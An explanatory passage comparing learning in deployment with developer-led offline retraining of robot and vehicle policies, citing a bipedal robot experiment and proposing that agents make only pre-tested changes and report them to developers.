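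Learning in use also suits local changes. If a company has robots in 1,000 hospitals and each hospital changes one rule a month, without it the developers would have to handle 1,000 changes a month, most of which would matter to only one hospital.

Developers can learn about rare events more easily than a single agent can, because they can combine the experience of many agents. If an event happens once every 10 million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet it about every five weeks, whereas a single car would probably never meet it. Developers can also test an update on old tasks, try it on a few agents first and withdraw it if it causes problems.

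Dai and colleagues show that offline retraining can work well. They collected about 30 minutes of data from a real two-legged robot that was either walking on oil or carrying 15 kg, about 80% of its own weight. They ran 20 different policies to get varied data. They then used the data to correct a learned simulator and retrained the robot's original policy inside it.

The original policy had failed every real trial. The retrained policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. In simulation with the load, the method handled 97% of commands, compared with 70% for rapid motor adaptation. This advantage is partly because each retrained policy specialises in one condition, so the robot may need another policy when somebody removes the load.

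Their experiments also show why developers need to test an update outside the simulator that produced it. The learned simulator, when trained on data from a single policy, predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy immediately collapsed in a more accurate simulator. Even a tested update may not work in use, as with Waymo's June 2026 fix for closed freeway lanes.

The two approaches can work together if developers decide in advance what an agent may change by itself. The hospital robot could switch to the service lift on the day the policy changes, because its developers have already tested that route. It would report the change to them, but it wouldn't change its speed past beds until they had tested a new version.
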